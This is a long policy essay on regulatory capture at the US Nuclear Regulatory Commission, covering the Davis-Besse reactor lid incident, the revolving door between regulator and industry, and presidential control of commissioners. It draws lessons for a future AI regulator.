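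FirstEnergy sent the NRC five letters arguing that the reactor was safe, and later admitted that they contained false statements. In one letter, the company said it had inspected the entire lid in 1996. But the engineer's video of that inspection showed that he couldn't see all of the lid because the openings around it were too small and badly placed. Another letter described a cleaning in 2000 that was meant to prepare the lid for a proper inspection, but workers had left substantial deposits of boric acid behind. FirstEnergy also sent a risk calculation that relied on the 1996 inspection. The engineer had assured the calculation's author that the inspection was as described, and had approved the letter claiming that he had seen the whole lid.

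At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy about the draft order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade it not to issue it. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor seven degrees cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The agency accepted. One NRC official later called the measures "window dressing". Other staff thought the operator would make a real difference, but after approving the delay they learned that the operator would also have other duties.

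The agency's own risk estimate also depended on the company. NRC staff put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious leak at 1 in 50 per year, partly on the basis of FirstEnergy's information. They multiplied this by FirstEnergy's estimate that such a leak would damage the core 1 time in 370:

$$\frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{370} = \frac{1}{18{,}500}\ \text{per year}$$

NRC guidance generally ruled out license changes that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year to the risk, and this estimate was more than five times that limit. The NRC (2004) told GAO that it was factually incorrect to say the risk exceeded accepted levels. Its officials argued that the extra risk was acceptable because it would last only seven weeks. GAO kept the criticism in its report and added that the calculation had left out corrosion of the lid.

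Davis-Besse shut down on February 16, 2002. Workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid, and in early March they found a hole in it the size of a pineapple. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

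### How much did the company's costs matter?

In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, reported that the agency had delayed mainly to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that it had started to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. GAO noted that this standard was absurd, since the NRC couldn't prove that the reactor was leaking without shutting it down to look. The Union of Concerned Scientists told GAO that an agency with that standard would probably never order a shutdown.

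The commissioners rejected most of Bell's report. The NRC's chairman replied on their behalf in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He accepted part of one finding and called the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the relevant experts had unanimously agreed that nozzle cracks posed no significant safety concern before mid-February, and that the cracks later found at the plant were within the range they had predicted. The staff took a year to publish their reasons, and he conceded that they should have documented them sooner.

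It is hard to say who was right because the NRC kept poor records. GAO found nothing in the agency's files to support or refute Bell's claim about costs, partly because nobody had documented the meeting at which the NRC made its decision. GAO also reported that some staff had worried about letting the plant keep running, although none told managers that a nozzle was likely to break off. Bell's account is plausible. Reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" was one of the NRC's official goals at the time, so staff could give weight to a company's costs without anyone pressuring them to.

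The argument over costs has received more attention than it deserves, because the hole had been growing for at least four years and an inspection in December would have found it only about seven weeks earlier. The NRC's more serious failure was to miss the earlier signs. Between late 1998 and May 2001, FirstEnergy had to clean boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times. A company official said that during the 2000 refueling outage he showed an NRC resident inspector photographs of rust-colored acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them but told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant. According to Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, an NRC executive later acknowledged an "institutional failure" during that outage.

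The new inspection system, whose adoption Senator Domenici's budget threat had sped up, didn't help either. Davis-Besse received only green ratings, the best available, from 2000 until workers found the hole. Under the new system, the NRC also kept inspectors from reporting problems it considered minor, which at the time included the leak. The system probably wasn't the main cause, though, because the NRC had also rated the plant a good performer under the old one.

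Davis-Besse comes closer to capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard than the 1998 budget threat did, because the danger to the public was real and FirstEnergy acted deliberately. But their definition doesn't fit the case well, because the company misled NRC staff about one decision and didn't need to win them over to its interests.

### What makes it safe to rely on the industry's work

A regulator that uses industry guidance needs staff who know enough to reject it. In the case of FLEX, someone at the NRC understood why a worker who can connect a pump in time might still fail to do so in a real emergency. At Davis-Besse, the resident inspectors saw several signs of a corroding lid but did not recognize them. The regional office that supervised them had been short of senior engineers for much of the previous few years. Staff also need permission to say no when the evidence is incomplete.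 The NRC's August 2001 request sensibly put the burden on each company to show that waiting was safe, but by November the agency was acting as though it had to prove that waiting was unsafe.

This kind of knowledge depends partly on independent research, which hourly fees do little to fund. In 1999 the NRC closed its office for studying problems at operating reactors and split the work among other offices to save money. France had responded to nozzle cracks by requiring extensive inspections and replacing lids that showed signs of cracking. The NRC knew about this, and in 1994 its staff had concluded that a leaking nozzle could corrode a lid. But they expected serious damage to take at least six years and didn't treat the problem as urgent.

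Publishing exceptions makes it harder for either side to concede a point unnoticed. An engineer outside the NRC could see which parts of the FLEX guide the staff had refused to endorse, and dispute the staff's judgment. Nobody could do that with the Davis-Besse decision, because the agency didn't publish its reasoning until after the hole had been reported in the news. Publication isn't enough by itself, since few people outside the industry have the time or expertise to comment on a technical guide.

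Access to raw data would have made the biggest difference at Davis-Besse. To check whether FirstEnergy had inspected the whole reactor lid in 1996, the NRC needed to watch the full video instead of relying on the company's description. At the trial of David Geisen, a FirstEnergy engineering manager convicted of misleading the NRC, prosecutors showed footage of boric acid blocking the inspection camera, according to the Department of Justice. For an AI regulator reading a developer's safety framework, the equivalent would be the full test results behind it.

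The NRC already required companies to give it complete and accurate information. It fined FirstEnergy a record $5.45 million for breaking this rule (NRC, 2006), and the company paid another $28 million to settle the criminal case. The prospect of such penalties presumably makes most companies more careful, but it didn't stop FirstEnergy. Prosecutors also reached their settlement nearly four years after workers found the hole. GAO warned the NRC not to place "undue reliance" on the rule.

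Inspectors at a plant can sometimes learn what the company hasn't reported. In February 2007, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found out from its resident inspectors at Davis-Besse that FirstEnergy had commissioned a new study of the hole for a dispute with its insurer. The study concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks, much faster than the company had told the agency.

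## People who move between the NRC and the nuclear industry

The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw signs of a corroding reactor lid and didn't recognize them. Hiring people with reactor experience makes that kind of mistake less likely, but many of them got it at companies the NRC regulates. NRC officials also leave to work for such companies. Critics say this revolving door makes the agency lenient, but studies of other regulators give mixed results.

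### Why the NRC hires from the industry and the navy

Utilities and the US Navy, whose submarines and aircraft carriers run on nuclear power, are among the few organizations that teach people to run a reactor. A navy veteran can bring reactor experience to the NRC without having worked for a company it licenses. Hiring veterans doesn't remove every tie to the industry, since utilities hire them too, and an inspector may have trained with the people who now run the plant.

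About a fifth of the 42 commissioners in the NRC's history had worked in the nuclear industry, and 17 percent had experience in the navy's nuclear program, according to Geiger. Three of the five current commissioners have both kinds of experience. Matthew Marzano was a reactor operator at the Braidwood plant in Illinois. Douglas Weaver was vice president of regulatory affairs at two reactor companies, Holtec and Westinghouse. Ho Nieh, the chairman, held the same title at Southern Nuclear, a utility. An operator learns how a control room works, while a vice president of regulatory affairs learns how to get the NRC's approval. Geiger cautions that nobody has shown that any such background makes a commissioner better or worse at the job.

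Economists have two rival accounts of how the prospect of an industry job affects a regulator. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, call them "rent seeking" and "human capital". Suppose an NRC engineer hopes to work for a utility that has just submitted a weak safety analysis. She might let it pass to please the company (rent seeking). Or she might point out its flaws to show her expertise, because a utility will pay well for someone who can find them before the NRC does (human capital). Either approach could get her the job, so the move alone doesn't show whether she was lenient.

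### Jeffrey Merrifield's job search

Jeffrey Merrifield's term as an NRC commissioner ended on June 30, 2007. Eleven days later, the Shaw Group announced that he would become a vice president of its power division. Shaw described itself as the country's largest provider of maintenance and modification work for nuclear plants, and it built new ones. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO 2007), a watchdog group, complained to the NRC's chairman, pointing out that Merrifield had championed an April 2007 rule easing restrictions on construction work at nuclear sites. He had also led a task force on faster licensing, whose recommendations the commission approved five days before he left.

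Hubert Bell, the inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), investigated Commissioner Merrifield's job search and summarized his findings for Congress in 2009. Merrifield had begun sensibly, by asking a lawyer to handle all job offers until his term ended, but he dropped this arrangement early and began negotiating with companies himself. He was supposed to stay out of decisions that affected those companies. He relied partly on his staff to spot such decisions, but never gave the staff the details they needed. While negotiating with three companies, he voted on two NRC staff proposals that could have benefited them financially.

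Bell's summary doesn't name Merrifield or the companies, but POGO obtained the investigation's files and identified the companies as Shaw, Westinghouse and General Electric. According to POGO's *IG Found Former NRC Commissioner Merrifield Violated Ethics Laws*, Merrifield disregarded advice from the NRC's general counsel and told his staff about his recusals only orally. One staff member explained that Merrifield didn't want a public records request to reveal his job search. When no offers came, he asked the chief executive of Exelon, the largest nuclear utility, to recommend him to Shaw and General Electric. The executive did so, and Merrifield later asked him what pay to request.

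The favor from Exelon is arguably more troubling than the two votes. Exelon ran more reactors than any other American company, so it constantly had business before the commission. A commissioner who asks such a company for help finding work owes it a favor.

It is a federal crime for officials to take part in a matter they know could affect the finances of a company they are negotiating with for a job. Bell referred the case to the US Attorney's Office in Maryland, which declined to prosecute. POGO then asked for civil penalties. In a letter to Vice President Biden, POGO wrote that the same office had turned down all 20 referrals it received under this law from 2004 through 2008. Bell also found that Merrifield had left Shaw's job offer off his final disclosure form and was late in reporting $3,552.47 in travel costs paid by prospective employers. According to POGO, Merrifield disclosed both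 only after Bell subpoenaed his records.

"My job search had no impact on any decision I made," Merrifield wrote in an email quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Bush Nuclear Regulator Contacted Potential Employers With Business Before Agency*.

The voting records partly support him. POGO described one of the votes as approving China's purchase of AP1000 reactors, a Westinghouse design in which Shaw had a financial interest. Bell didn't name the proposal, but it was probably a plan for the NRC to cooperate with China's nuclear safety regulator on the AP1000. The US Department of Energy was already dealing with the purchase itself. Gregory Jaczko, a commissioner who sometimes voted against the majority, also approved the plan, according to his *Notation Vote Response Sheet*. Merrifield signed the resulting memorandum for the agency (NRC, 2007).

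The other vote was on the criteria for emergency cooling systems, and POGO said the change would benefit Westinghouse, of which Shaw owned a fifth. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2005) shows that Merrifield voted for a proposed rule on the same subject in July 2005, about two years before these negotiations, and that Jaczko voted against it.

There is little evidence that Merrifield's job search changed NRC policy. But the agency would have struggled to notice if it had, because it depended on him to say which companies he was talking to.

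### Ho Nieh's return to the NRC

Ho Nieh has moved from the NRC to the nuclear industry and back. He began as a resident inspector at the NRC and rose to run its Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which licenses and oversees reactors. In 2021 he became Southern Nuclear's vice president of regulatory affairs. (He started in March according to the NRC's *Chairman Ho K. Nieh* (2026), but in September according to Southern Nuclear's *Ho Nieh*.) The company later lent him to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety organization. He returned to the NRC as a commissioner on December 4, 2025, and President Trump made him chairman five weeks later.

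Nieh is mainly a regulator by background. In his Senate testimony, he said he had spent 23 of his 32 years in nuclear energy at the NRC (Nieh, 2025). He is also the first former resident inspector to serve on the commission, so he knows from experience how much an inspector can miss. At the same hearing, he promised to "100 percent stay committed to the independent safety mission," according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nieh confirmed for the NRC*.

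Geiger reports that Nieh, as chairman, told a 2026 industry conference that the NRC "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment". The ADVANCE Act and the president who appointed him both pushed the agency in that direction, so although a critic could attribute the statement to his years at a utility, a chairman who had never worked in the industry might have said the same.

Federal ethics rules generally keep a new official out of cases involving a company that employed them in the previous year, unless the agency authorizes them to take part. Nieh was an officer of Southern Nuclear until he joined the commission, so this restriction applies to him until about December 2026, unless he agreed to stricter terms. It covers only specific cases, such as a license application from Southern Nuclear. It doesn't stop him from voting on a general rule that would save money for every utility, including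 his old employer, and the commission is now rewriting most of its rules.

### What the conflict-of-interest rules leave out

Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government in a specific case on which they did substantial work. Senior officials also have a one-year cooling-off period, during which they can't contact their old agency on someone else's behalf to influence its decisions. Cooling-off periods for senior officials are among the most common remedies for capture worldwide, according to *Revolving Doors* (2021).

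These rules restrict what former officials do in their new jobs, but they don't stop them from taking the jobs. Merrifield could join Shaw at once, provided he didn't lobby the NRC for a year. A former official can also advise colleagues who contact the agency, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes about an official who left the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The permanent ban usually doesn't cover general rules, because they have no specific parties. An official who helps write a rule can therefore leave and work on it for a company.

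The NRC also bans certain employees, along with their spouses and minor children, from owning shares or bonds in companies on a list of nuclear businesses. In 2009 Bell's office found that the list left out some companies that had applied for licenses but didn't have them yet, and the NRC agreed to add them. The ban doesn't cover future salaries in the industry, which may be worth far more to an official than a few shares.

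The main safeguard for conflicts that remain is recusal, where an official stays out of a decision, but it works only if someone knows about the conflict. After the Merrifield case, POGO recommended that commissioners give written recusals to the chairman and the agency's ethics lawyer. It also wanted the NRC to drop its position that conflict rules needn't cover reactor vendors and contractors, which would include companies like Shaw. Written recusals would take little effort and would have addressed the failure that Bell found. An official might reasonably want to keep a job search private, but the ethics lawyer could keep the recusals confidential until the official leaves.

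Part-time advisers can have conflicts too. The NRC's advisory committee on the medical uses of radioactive materials reviewed a petition to change the agency's rules. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC OIG Releases Report on Appearance of Conflict of Interest Involving Members* describes an investigation into that review. Two of the committee's 13 members held leadership positions in a professional organization that was actively opposing the petition.

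Resident inspectors work at the same plant every day and may come to see it as its managers do. The NRC has traditionally limited them to seven years at one site. A similar limit might suit the government evaluators whom one draft bill in Congress would place inside AI companies. After each rotation, though, the new inspector needs time to learn which noises and leaks are normal. Rotation also doesn't stop inspectors from hoping for a job with the company or moving to another of its plants.

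One of Bell's audits suggests that people who work closer to plants may also sympathize with them more. The NRC tests plants' security by staging mock attacks. Most regional staff the auditors interviewed thought these exercises were too adversarial, while headquarters staff who gave an opinion thought they were fair. The auditors attributed the disagreement partly to poor communication and differences in professional background, and found that it hadn't compromised the inspections. Regional staff may also have been right that some of the exercises were too adversarial.

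The NRC can reduce its reliance on the industry by hiring graduates and training them itself. In 1980, after Three Mile Island, it set up a training center in Chattanooga, Tennessee, which by 2009 had four reactor simulators. Trainees can learn from a simulator how a reactor behaves in an emergency, but it can't replace years of maintaining old equipment or dealing with managers who want to restart a plant. Training also takes time, and in a 2009 survey staff said that their workload and a shortage of classes made it harder to get.

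Technical training doesn't necessarily make people skeptical, either. Bell's office reviewed 658 security concerns raised with the NRC between 2004 and 2007. The agency passed 257 of them to the companies involved, which confirmed 17.5 percent. Of the 401 that it kept or sent to other agencies, investigators confirmed 25.7 percent. This comparison is rough, because staff may have passed on the weaker complaints. But the review also found that regional staff typically took the companies' answers at face value. Staff can defer to a company like this even if they have no hope of working for it.

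### Studies of other regulators

Critics of the revolving door have relied largely on anecdotes, as Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door* points out. Researchers have since studied it in several agencies, though none of those agencies is much like the NRC.

The regulators most similar to resident inspectors are probably the Australian nursing-home inspectors studied in Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992). Using data on the inspectors' attitudes, careers and enforcement work, Makkai and Braithwaite found three separate kinds of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the problems nursing homes had in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Former senior managers from the industry tended to be less tough in their attitudes. Inspectors who hoped to get an industry job were more likely to identify with the industry or sympathize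 with its problems, but those who had come from the industry were not.

These attitudes and career histories did little to explain how tough the inspectors were in enforcing the rules. Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends mostly on the situation, not on a person's past, and that restricting hiring to or from the industry was a flawed policy.

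This result should apply fairly well to inspectors at nuclear plants, who also visit a site, meet its managers and decide how seriously to take what they find. It is weaker evidence about NRC engineers reviewing a new reactor design, because their work is more technical and they rely more on the company's data.

Evidence for the human capital account comes mainly from securities regulation. deHaan and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of misleading accounting between 1990 and 2007. They compared the lawyers' later jobs with three measures of how the cases turned out. About a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. Overall, the results fit the idea that lawyers hoping to move into private practice enforce the law more aggressively.

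However, an early draft of the study found "some support" for the idea that lawyers became more lenient in their last year at the SEC, according to IR Magazine's *Companies defended by former SEC lawyers may suffer greater penalties, study shows*. That would fit the Merrifield case, in which the problems came in his last months at the NRC. The study's measures of career incentives and oversight, which Hayes (2015) examined in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, are also open to question. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still called research on the SEC's staff inconclusive.

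The SEC finding probably doesn't apply well to the NRC. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who can win cases, and it may get more business when the SEC is aggressive. A utility pays for strict regulation itself, so while it might still respect an inspector who finds real problems, it has a much stronger reason than a law firm to prefer one who doesn't.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite pattern at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers. The extra patents also tended to be of lower quality, as measured by citations from later patents.

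Approving a patent resembles licensing a reactor more than suing a company for fraud does, so this finding deserves some weight. The nuclear industry also has few employers, so an NRC engineer can easily guess who might hire her. But a patent examiner handles many applications, often with little supervision, and one bad patent rarely attracts attention. A reactor license goes through a team of reviewers, an expert committee and the commission. A lenient engineer would have to get a weak analysis past all of them, although this protection shrinks if the others accept her conclusions unchecked.

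None of these studies measured nuclear safety, so they don't show whether the revolving door has made the NRC more lenient. The patent results and the inspectors' attitudes both suggest that officials' future jobs are a bigger concern than their past ones. That favors closely monitoring officials who are about to leave, rather than banning the hiring of people from the industry.

### The cost of strict bans

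A ban on recruiting from the industry would have kept three of the current commissioners off the commission, but it would do more harm at the staff level. Geiger reports that the employees who left the NRC in 2025 included its top manager, its general counsel and many of its most senior technical experts. The agency would struggle to replace that expertise quickly if it could hire only graduates, navy veterans and people from national laboratories or universities.

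A long ban on working for the industry after leaving the NRC would also shrink the pool of applicants, because people think about their next job before they accept one at the agency. Many of the employers that hire reactor engineers are companies the NRC regulates. An engineer who couldn't work for them for five years after leaving might never join. A larger share of those who did join would have no prospects elsewhere. An AI regulator would face the same problem, with a wider gap between government and industry pay.

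The strongest case for banning officials from taking industry jobs is that companies can reward leniency without making an explicit deal. In the mathematical model in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023), officials only need to see which of their predecessors got good jobs. Unlike bribery, this exchange requires no agreement that a whistleblower could reveal, so it may leave no evidence, and written recusals would not stop it. The paper finds that closing the revolving door can prevent this kind of capture but creates other inefficiencies. It concludes that it is usually better to make permission to take an industry job depend on what the official reported about the company.

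A rule that officials could work only for companies they had ruled against would be hard to apply literally at the NRC, because it would give them a reason to invent objections. A more practical rule would have independent engineers recheck an official's recent decisions about a company before the official could take a job there. This could work for a license review with a full written record, but it would be less useful for checking an inspector who chose not to look behind a panel.

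Strict limits make more sense for commissioners than for engineers. There are only five commissioners, each has a vote on every major rule, and the whole industry sees where they go next. Some good candidates might turn down the post if they couldn't join a nuclear company for two years afterwards, but the president needs to find only about one new commissioner a year. The government could pay departing commissioners during the cooling-off period, which would cost very little in a budget of nearly $1 billion. Paying them would also make it easier to forbid them from seeking industry jobs while they still have a vote.

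## Commissioners, presidents and the NRC's independence

Congress tried to protect the NRC's commissioners from presidents as well as from companies, and no president dismissed one for 50 years, until President Trump removed Christopher Hanson in June 2025. A year later, in a case about another agency, the Supreme Court struck down the kind of legal protection commissioners had relied on. But presidents had always been able to influence the NRC without dismissing anyone, by choosing its chairman and filling its vacancies. Disputes in 2011 and 2019 show how much these powers mattered.

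### What Congress wanted from a commission

The commissioners have equal votes, so a decision by a full commission needs three of the five. One term expires each year, so a new president inherits most of the members and policy shouldn't swing with every election. No more than three members can belong to the same party, which keeps a president from packing the commission with allies and leaves seats for people with a reason to object.

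Senate confirmation gives the legislature a say in who becomes a commissioner. In its report on the bill that created the agency, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations insisted on confirmation even for Atomic Energy Commission members moving to the new agency, because the new agency had a different mission. The committee also wanted the commissioners to include experts in reactor safety, health and environmental science. The final law requires no particular expertise, and Geiger found that 14 of the 20 commissioners since 1996 had a background in politics.

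The last safeguard is for-cause protection, a rule that a president may remove an official only for stated faults. The U.S. Code's *Establishment and transfers* lists three for NRC commissioners: "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Policy disagreement isn't among them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) observes that such clauses, combined with fixed terms, gave officials considerable independence, although they could still choose to follow the president.

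The chairman's job, which has included managing the staff since 1980, never had this protection. A president can give it to another commissioner at any time. Reagan and Obama each changed the chairman soon after taking office, and Trump did so in both 2017 and 2025.

### The revolt against Gregory Jaczko, 2011–12

In 2009 Obama chose Gregory Jaczko, a physicist who had worked for Senator Harry Reid of Nevada, a leading opponent of the Yucca Mountain waste repository. In October 2011 the other four commissioners, two Democrats and two Republicans, complained about him to the White House. They accused him of bullying senior staff, ordering them to withhold or change advice meant for the whole commission, and trying to intimidate the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Members of Congress then made the criticism public, as World Nuclear News' *Jaczko under fire* reports. At a hearing that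 December, William Magwood, one of the Democrats, said Jaczko's outbursts had left women at the agency in tears. Jaczko denied bullying anyone.

Jaczko saw the revolt as resistance to safety measures. After the NRC's task force reported on Fukushima in July 2011, he asked the commission to decide on its recommendations within 90 days, but some of his colleagues wanted the staff to study them first. In February 2012 he cast the only vote against licensing the two new reactors at Vogtle, because the license didn't bind the company to make the changes that Fukushima might require. His memoir, *Confessions of a Rogue Nuclear Regulator* (2019), describes an industry with far too much influence over the commission and Congress.

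Some of the complaints about Jaczko's conduct were justified. The law gives every commissioner full access to information, and the 1980 reorganization made the chairman responsible for keeping the others "fully and currently informed". In June 2011 Hubert Bell, the inspector general, found that Jaczko hadn't been open with his colleagues about his plan to end the NRC's review of Yucca Mountain, although he had stayed within his legal powers. Jaczko's own account is also harder to accept because commissioners from both parties joined the revolt, and because the same four colleagues were on the commission that ordered the main post-Fukushima changes in March 2012. Still, a dispute over which papers commissioners see is partly about policy. Jaczko was also right that slow decisions carried a risk, since a later commission might be less willing to act.

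The other four commissioners had no power to remove Jaczko, and Obama didn't demote him. Jaczko announced his resignation in May 2012, about a year before his term was due to end. Stopping the Yucca Mountain review was political control that went against the industry's wishes. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume the review, because Congress had required it and the agency still had money for it.

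President Carter gave the NRC chairman more power in 1980 because investigators of Three Mile Island found that nobody was in charge. The change also meant that one person could control what the other four commissioners knew. A new regulator could keep a strong chairman and reduce this risk with a simple rule requiring staff to send their papers to every member at the same time.

### The 2019 vote on floods and earthquakes

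Plants had designed their FLEX strategies around old estimates of floods and earthquakes. The NRC's staff later drafted a permanent rule that would have required every plant to prepare for the recalculated hazards. On January 24, 2019, the commission voted 3–2 to remove that requirement. Chairman Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, all Republicans, formed the majority. Jeff Baran, a Democrat, and Stephen Burns, an independent, dissented.

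The majority argued that the NRC was already reviewing the new hazards plant by plant and could order changes where it found a need. They held that a blanket requirement added little and that the agency hadn't justified it under the rules that restrict new demands on existing plants. The dissenters answered that the NRC had spent years learning what floods and earthquakes the plants might face, and would now let plants prepare only for estimates made decades earlier. Many owners had already adjusted their plans to the new estimates, but without a requirement, they could later abandon those improvements, and inspectors would have little to enforce.

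I'd call the majority's case respectable but weak on that last point.

The 2016 election explains this result at least as well as industry capture does, although the industry preferred the narrower rule and Caputo had once worked for Exelon. In 2015 the commission, whose members then included Svinicki, Baran and Burns, had confirmed that plants must take the new flood figures into account. Caputo and Wright joined in 2018, on Trump's nomination, and their votes made the majority for the narrower rule. The commission dropped a requirement that its staff had spent years preparing because the vote came after those two vacancies were filled, and nobody had to dismiss a commissioner or break a rule to bring this about.

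### The changes since 2025

For decades a White House budget office had reviewed draft rules from ordinary departments. In February 2025 Trump extended that review to independent agencies, including the NRC. This gives officials who answer directly to the president a chance to seek changes to the NRC's draft rules, and the commissioners' published votes don't show who asked for what.

The executive order of May 2025, which also set the 18-month limit on reactor reviews, told the agency to rewrite its regulations wholesale. Proposed rules were due within nine months and final ones within 18. The order also told the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy Departments about radiation limits. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects that both departments have reasons to want AI adopted quickly and lack the relevant experience. (The objection about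 experience is doubtful, since both have run reactors or nuclear sites for decades.)

Three weeks after the order, Trump dismissed Hanson, a Democrat he had already replaced as chairman in January. Caputo resigned at the end of July, which left three commissioners, the legal minimum for doing business. Two of the three were Democrats, so the dismissal hadn't given the president's party a majority. Trump then filled the vacancies, and by the end of December the commission had five members again for the first time in more than a year.

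The new commission has moved quickly. In March it finished a licensing framework for advanced reactors 21 months before the legal deadline. In November it issued a construction permit for a four-reactor plant in Texas on an 18-month schedule, the third advanced reactor project it had cleared for construction that year (Simon August, 2026, *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*). In July it proposed fixed thresholds for radiation doses, to replace the requirement that plants keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. That proposal came about five months after the president's deadline for proposed rules, so the agency doesn't treat all of his deadlines as absolute.

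In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to Nieh whose signatories counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They support efficient regulation but doubt that the NRC has assessed the combined effect of so many changes on safety. They asked for the reasons behind each change and for the formal objections NRC staff had filed. This seems the right request. Any one revision may be sensible, and several answer complaints critics have made for decades, but a reviewer who approves a smaller safety margin in one rule may be relying on a margin that a colleague is removing from another.

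The NRC is also narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel designs and issues important for safety. Nieh says this "focuses that expertise where it matters most", and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Repeat reviews of a familiar reactor design probably waste experts' time. But somebody has to decide what counts as familiar, and that decision is risky because an independent panel is most useful when it notices a problem the agency's staff have missed.

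Most of this is political control that happens to favor the industry. The president gave the orders in public, and Congress had pushed the NRC in the same direction in 2019 and 2024. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that companies caused the shift and that the shift harmed the public. Nobody can measure any harm yet because the new plants aren't running.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of for-cause protection

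In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and protects consumers. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but didn't accuse them of any fault. Slaughter sued, relying on a 1935 precedent that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection against removal without cause.

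Six Supreme Court justices overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who use it must answer to him, and he must be able to remove them at will, which lets voters know whom to blame. Roberts also argued that independence from the president often just makes an agency more obedient to Congress. The NRC's experience supports that point. In 1998 its commissioners could be removed only for cause, but the agency still changed its plans within weeks because a Senate subcommittee threatened its budget.

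Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, gave nuclear energy as her first example of work that Congress and past presidents had wanted to keep at a distance from party politics. She quoted the 1935 decision's statement that someone who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

The ruling decided only the FTC's case. But the NRC's removal clause lists the same three faults, and the NRC writes binding rules, decides cases and penalizes companies, which are the powers the majority called executive. A commissioner who challenged a dismissal now would almost certainly lose.

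The same goes for any new federal agency that could fine an AI developer or block a model. On the same day, in a separate case, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's particular history, which an AI agency couldn't claim. The majority also noted that some official bodies have no executive power, and contrasted enforcement with work "of an investigative and informative nature" that helps Congress legislate. An institute that tested models and reported to Congress might therefore keep for-cause protection, but it would probably lose that protection if it gained the power to act on its findings. None of this binds state agencies or other countries' regulators.

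Staff below the top may also have less job security. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court didn't say whether a president can directly remove officials appointed by an agency's leaders. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, noted that the government had already moved to put tens of thousands more positions outside the usual civil service protections. For an AI regulator, the job security of staff could matter more than that of commissioners, because engineers who could earn far more at a developer take a government job partly because it is secure.

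According to the Research Service, Congress can still require a minimum number of members for an agency to act, or require more than a simple majority so that at least one member from the minority party has to agree, and the Senate can refuse to confirm replacements. All of these measures work by stopping an agency from acting. At the NRC, that would keep many existing rules in place, but a new AI agency would have no rules to preserve until it voted for some. Even at the NRC, a four-vote requirement in 2019 could have blocked the weaker rule but couldn't have produced the stronger one.

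The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Republicans expected the ruling to make the government more accountable to voters, while Democrats and some former officials feared it would politicize regulation of nuclear energy and other areas. Supporters of the ruling have a serious argument, because for-cause protection shields lazy or captured commissioners as well as brave ones, and a president who can dismiss commissioners can remove the captured ones. But a president can just as easily dismiss the independent ones, and the power gives companies a single office to lobby instead of five people whose terms end in different years.

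### Demand for electricity from AI companies

AI companies have become a new source of pressure on the NRC, because their data centers need a lot of power. Guerra and Khlaaf examine this pressure in *Fission for Algorithms* (November 2025), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that the companies' claims of urgency have put "unprecedented pressure on regulators" to reconsider long-established safety principles. They think talk of an AI arms race makes it easier to justify weaker oversight on national security grounds, and that the benefits of AI will then distort decisions about how much radiation risk the public should accept. They also worry about conflicts of interest when AI companies invest in the firms that will build and run their reactors.

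AI companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra nuclear power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt, and nuclear projects often take 10 to 20 years. Faster licensing can't deliver that much power by 2028, so a regulator that takes risks to meet the companies' timetable would gain little.

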